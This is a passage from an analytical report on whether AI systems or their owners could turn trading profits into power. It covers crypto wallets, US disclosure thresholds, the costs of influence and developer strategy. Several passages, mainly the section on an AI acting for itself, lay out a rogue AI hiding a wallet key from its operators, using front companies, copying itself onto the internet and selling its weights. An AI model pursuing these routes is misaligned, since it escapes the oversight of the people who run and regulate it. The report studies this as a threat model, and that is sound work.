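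Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because an AI can create a wallet without showing any identification. Anyone who knows the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it, so the AI would have to hide the key from the people who run its computers. It could then trade coins, or tokens that track share prices, though these tokens usually carry no voting rights. The companies that issue dollar-backed coins can freeze them, and large exchanges check a customer's identity before they pay out dollars. In 2024, a chatbot called Truth Terminal became famous for promoting a memecoin, and its wallet came to hold coins worth millions of dollars, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet.

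### What regulators and brokers can see

A trader who grows large in the United States has to report it. The main thresholds are:

| Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large traders | Trades of $20 million or 2 million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month | About ten days | The SEC |
| Investment managers | $100 million in American-listed shares | 45 days after each quarter | The public |
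| Large shareholders | More than 5% of a company's voting shares | Usually five business days, longer for some institutions | The public |
| Very large shareholders | More than 10% of a company's shares | Ten days, then two business days after each trade | The public |
| Buyers of large stakes | About $134 million of a company's voting shares, with an exemption for passive stakes of up to 10% | Before the purchase | Antitrust agencies |

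Brokers report much smaller customers too. They send a record of every share order, with a code for the customer, to a database that regulators can search. They tell the tax authority how much a customer received from selling shares. They must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury.

Chen and Pu's web-search strategy sells and rebuys 57% of its portfolio every day, so an account of about $8 million would reach the large-trader threshold of $200 million in trades a month. At its most profitable size, about $47 million, the account would still be too small to have to publish its holdings. The SEC would know who legally owns it, but the public might never learn that the account exists.

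An AI could split its money among many front companies to stay below the thresholds. That would usually be illegal, because trades by accounts under common control must be added together, as must the holdings of shareholders who act together. It would also be risky, because each front adds a person who could reveal the scheme or steal the money, and software can detect accounts that repeatedly make the same trades.

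Public disclosure is also slow. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had about $11 billion in the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk at the end of June 2026, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026). The filing that disclosed these holdings came out in mid-August, about two weeks after the fund had sold most of its listed shares in an emergency.

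These reports also list the owner or manager of the shares, but not who chose the shares. If an AI made all the decisions at an ordinary investment company, the company could file every form correctly and nobody outside would learn of the AI's role.

### What influence costs

Suppose an AI does keep its profits. The table compares some costs of influence with two estimates of annual profit from earlier in the report: $7.2 million for Chen and Pu's strategy and $3 billion for a hypothetical AI that makes 2% a day. The price of computing comes from a comment on *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a 2026 essay about AI companies' business plans. The other costs are rounded.

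| What the money pays for | Cost | Time needed at $7.2 million a year | Time needed at $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winning campaign for a seat in the US House | $3 million | 5 months | Less than a day |
| Engine No. 1's stake in ExxonMobil in 2021 | $40 million | 6 years | 5 days |
| Elon Musk's spending on the 2024 US elections | $290 million | 40 years | 5 weeks |
| 5% of the median company in the Russell 1000 | $760 million | 106 years | 3 months |
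| A gigawatt of computing for one year | $12–15 billion | 1,700–2,100 years | 4–5 years |
| 5% of a company worth $5 trillion | $250 billion | 35,000 years | 83 years |

A 5% stake in a company usually brings attention from its managers, but not control. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, worth roughly $2 trillion, but does not run the companies it invests in.

Money doesn't reliably buy political power either. Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections and then received a prominent role in the new administration. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only the caucus in American Samoa. An AI couldn't legally donate, and a person who donated the AI's money under their own name could be committing a crime.

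Trading profits look tiny next to the world economy, which produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year. A profit of $3 billion is 0.0025% of that, and even the record $543 billion that all hedge funds made for their investors in 2025 is less than half a percent.

Small sums sometimes buy a lot of influence, so comparisons with the whole economy can mislead. With just 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on the company's board because much larger investors voted for its candidates. The Soviet Union and then Russia paid the CIA officer Aldrich Ames about $2.5 million for secrets that led to the deaths of at least ten agents. An AI that was good at persuading people, or at finding people who needed money, might not have to be very rich to gain influence.

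Trading profits could also buy useful amounts of computing cheaply. At $12–15 billion per gigawatt per year, a server with eight advanced chips that draws 12 kilowatts would cost about $144,000 to $180,000 a year. One such server is enough to run a large open-weight model outside its developer's control. The profits from Chen and Pu's strategy could pay for 40 to 50 of them, far too few to train a leading model but enough to run many copies of an existing one. If AI can do most jobs, money may also bring more power, since its owner could rent computers to do work that once required many people's cooperation.

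An AI that won trillions of dollars from the stock market probably could not keep doing so. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried that such an AI would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make people trade in person, rather than let one trader become so dominant. Other traders might also stop trading with someone who always won. These responses would not stop an AI that quietly made a few million dollars.

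### Trading or selling the model

A company with an excellent model can also earn money by selling access to it. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the company takes in $7.2 million in about an hour and $3 billion in 16 days. It still had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter because models are so expensive to develop and run.

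The best trading firms earn comparable sums. In 2025, Jane Street made a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue, and Citadel Securities made about $12.2 billion (Sen 2026, Reuters). Jane Street has only 3,500 employees, but part of its profit came from the rising value of its stakes in private companies (Bloomberg, *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul*, 2026). Non-bank trading firms together had revenue of $114 billion in 2025 (Hedgeweek, *Non-bank trading firms surge*, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about 60% of that.

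Trading firms probably keep more of their revenue. XTX Markets, for example, kept more than 40% of its 2025 revenue as profit after tax. But trading profits can suddenly turn into losses. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, mainly because it had invested in Situational Awareness, according to Securities Times (证券时报).

AI services are also easier to expand than trading. A developer with enough computers can sell the same model to a new customer without worsening the service for existing ones, but a trader who doubles an order pays more per share.

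The best argument for trading is that sharing an edge makes it less valuable. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* claims that an edge's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it, so a developer might earn more by keeping its best model to itself. Kyle's model of informed trading supports a weaker version. If $n$ competing traders all know a share's true value and trade once, their expected profits add up to

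$$\sigma_v\,\sigma_u\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{n+1}$$

where $\sigma_v$ measures how uncertain the share's value is and $\sigma_u$ the size of noise traders' orders. With two traders the total is 94% of what one would make alone. With ten it is 57%, and with 100 it is 20%. If the traders can trade repeatedly, they race to use the information and the profit disappears much faster.

When competitors use the same model, only its value for trading falls. A programmer who uses a model to fix software loses nothing when a competitor uses it too. A developer that withheld a model from everyone to trade with it would give up all the revenue from programmers, lawyers and other customers. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, nevertheless expects a company with superhuman AI to hide it for as long as possible and make its first profits in financial markets, according to Nikulina's *Financial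 markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes*. For a developer with Anthropic's sales, hiding a new model would make sense only if trading brought in more than the extra billions that customers would pay for it.

The essay replies that selling access to AI may stop being profitable, because cheaper open models catch up within 6 to 12 months. But rivals could also trade with those open models, which would shrink a developer's advantage in trading too. One comment on the essay compares AI developers to the owners of shopping centers, who usually rent space to shops instead of running them. A developer could both sell access and trade, though banks and hedge funds might be reluctant to send their research to a company that trades against them.

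### What AI developers have said and done

Developers have considered trading for years. According to Merchant's article for the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's Sam Altman was asked in 2019 how the company would make money. He said that it had no idea, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". OpenAI then built a large business by selling access to its models.

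DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tried trading more directly. It began talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in 2015 and later continued the project alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers, but the project gradually ended. Former employees say its AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but that markets proved difficult and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had other priorities.

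There is less evidence about the present. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* mentions a rumor that Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, trades with its own models, but traces it only to a post on X and hearsay. DeepSeek's link to the hedge fund High-Flyer is weak evidence too, because the fund came before the AI company. Developers have been more open about restricting their employees' trading. In December 2025, four accounts on the prediction market Polymarket made more than $13,000 by betting on the release date of an OpenAI model, and The Information reported that more technology companies were extending their insider trading bans to such bets.

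Trading firms have started to build their own AI. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* describes how Hudson River Trading trains models in a data center inside a Norwegian mountain. General models from OpenAI and Anthropic are poorly suited to predicting a price two minutes ahead from years of market data, so an AI developer that wanted to compete with trading firms would need more than a better general model.

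### An AI acting for itself

An AI without a legal owner's help is in the weakest position, because it has to beat the market, hide from its developer, and either find a front or use cryptocurrency. Its trading would probably not bring it much profit or concentrated power, though a modest success could pay for servers and human helpers.

An AI might have intellectual property to sell that is worth more than its forecasts. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine a company called Alpha that spends $1 trillion to train an AI named Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. If the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. If the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, it would take almost 200,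 a weakness a reader pointed out in the comments. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and other funds would pay a lot for those.

Alice could also sell its own weights, the numbers that make the model work, to a rival called Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times its training cost, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta gets 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from their assumptions ($1 trillion × ½ × 10%), but the upper one should be $750 billion ($3 trillion × ½ × 50%).

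Both figures are probably too high for a real sale. Another reader objected that two sellers can undercut each other until little profit remains. Open models would also soon reduce the value of the weights. Beta would risk lawsuits, and Alice might sell another copy to someone else. Still, a thousandth of the lower figure would be $50 million, about seven times the estimated yearly profit from Chen and Pu's strategy.

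Other readers thought Xu and Shulman paid too much attention to money, because an AI that could hack or deceive might use a company's resources without owning them. One reader compared such an AI to the sixteenth-century European conquerors, who defeated much larger and richer societies. If these readers are right, an AI could become dangerous without trading, and limits on trading profits would offer little protection.

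### A company or state with a better model

A company avoids most of the problems with control because it can own shares, borrow money and hire lawyers. With a clearly better forecasting model, it could make ordinary profits, possibly billions of dollars a year. It could spend them on computing and widen its lead, so trading might add to a concentration of power that had other causes. A gigawatt of computing costs $12–15 billion a year, so a trading profit of $5 billion would pay for about a third to two-fifths of a gigawatt for a year. Successful AI developers can already raise such sums from customers and investors, so trading would matter most to a company with a strong model but few customers.

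People who predict AI's progress well can also profit without having an AI make the trades. An investor quoted in Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount* (2025) said Aschenbrenner reasoned that advanced AI would affect the economy so much that investors could capture the full gain only in the most liquid markets. His fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and at one point managed more than $20 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街* (2026). Then AI shares fell, and because the fund had borrowed heavily, it had to sell about $16 billion of shares to Citadel within 24 hours. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026)). Aschenbrenner may still be right about AI in the long run, but he lost much of the wealth that could have given him influence.

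Trading profits are almost irrelevant to a large state. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $3 billion would cover less than four hours of its spending. A state with a superior model would gain much more from using it in its military, intelligence services or economy than from trading with it.

### Ordinary users

Millions of people using the same trading agent are unlikely to gain power or unusual profits. BeInCrypto's *Why no expert would recommend AI trading bots* quotes the crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi's argument that if an ordinary model contains a profitable strategy, "Jane Street is doing it right now". He similarly argues that customers have no reason to pay an agent more for its labor than the developer charges for the same model, since millions of identical copies exist. A user could still gain an edge from information that the model lacks.

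*Keeping capital is the challenge* recommends that ordinary investors hold a broad index fund instead of trading against institutions that have powerful AI. If AI makes companies much more profitable, people who own such funds will share in the gains without forecasting anything. They will not gain much influence over the companies, because the firms that manage the funds usually cast the shareholder votes.
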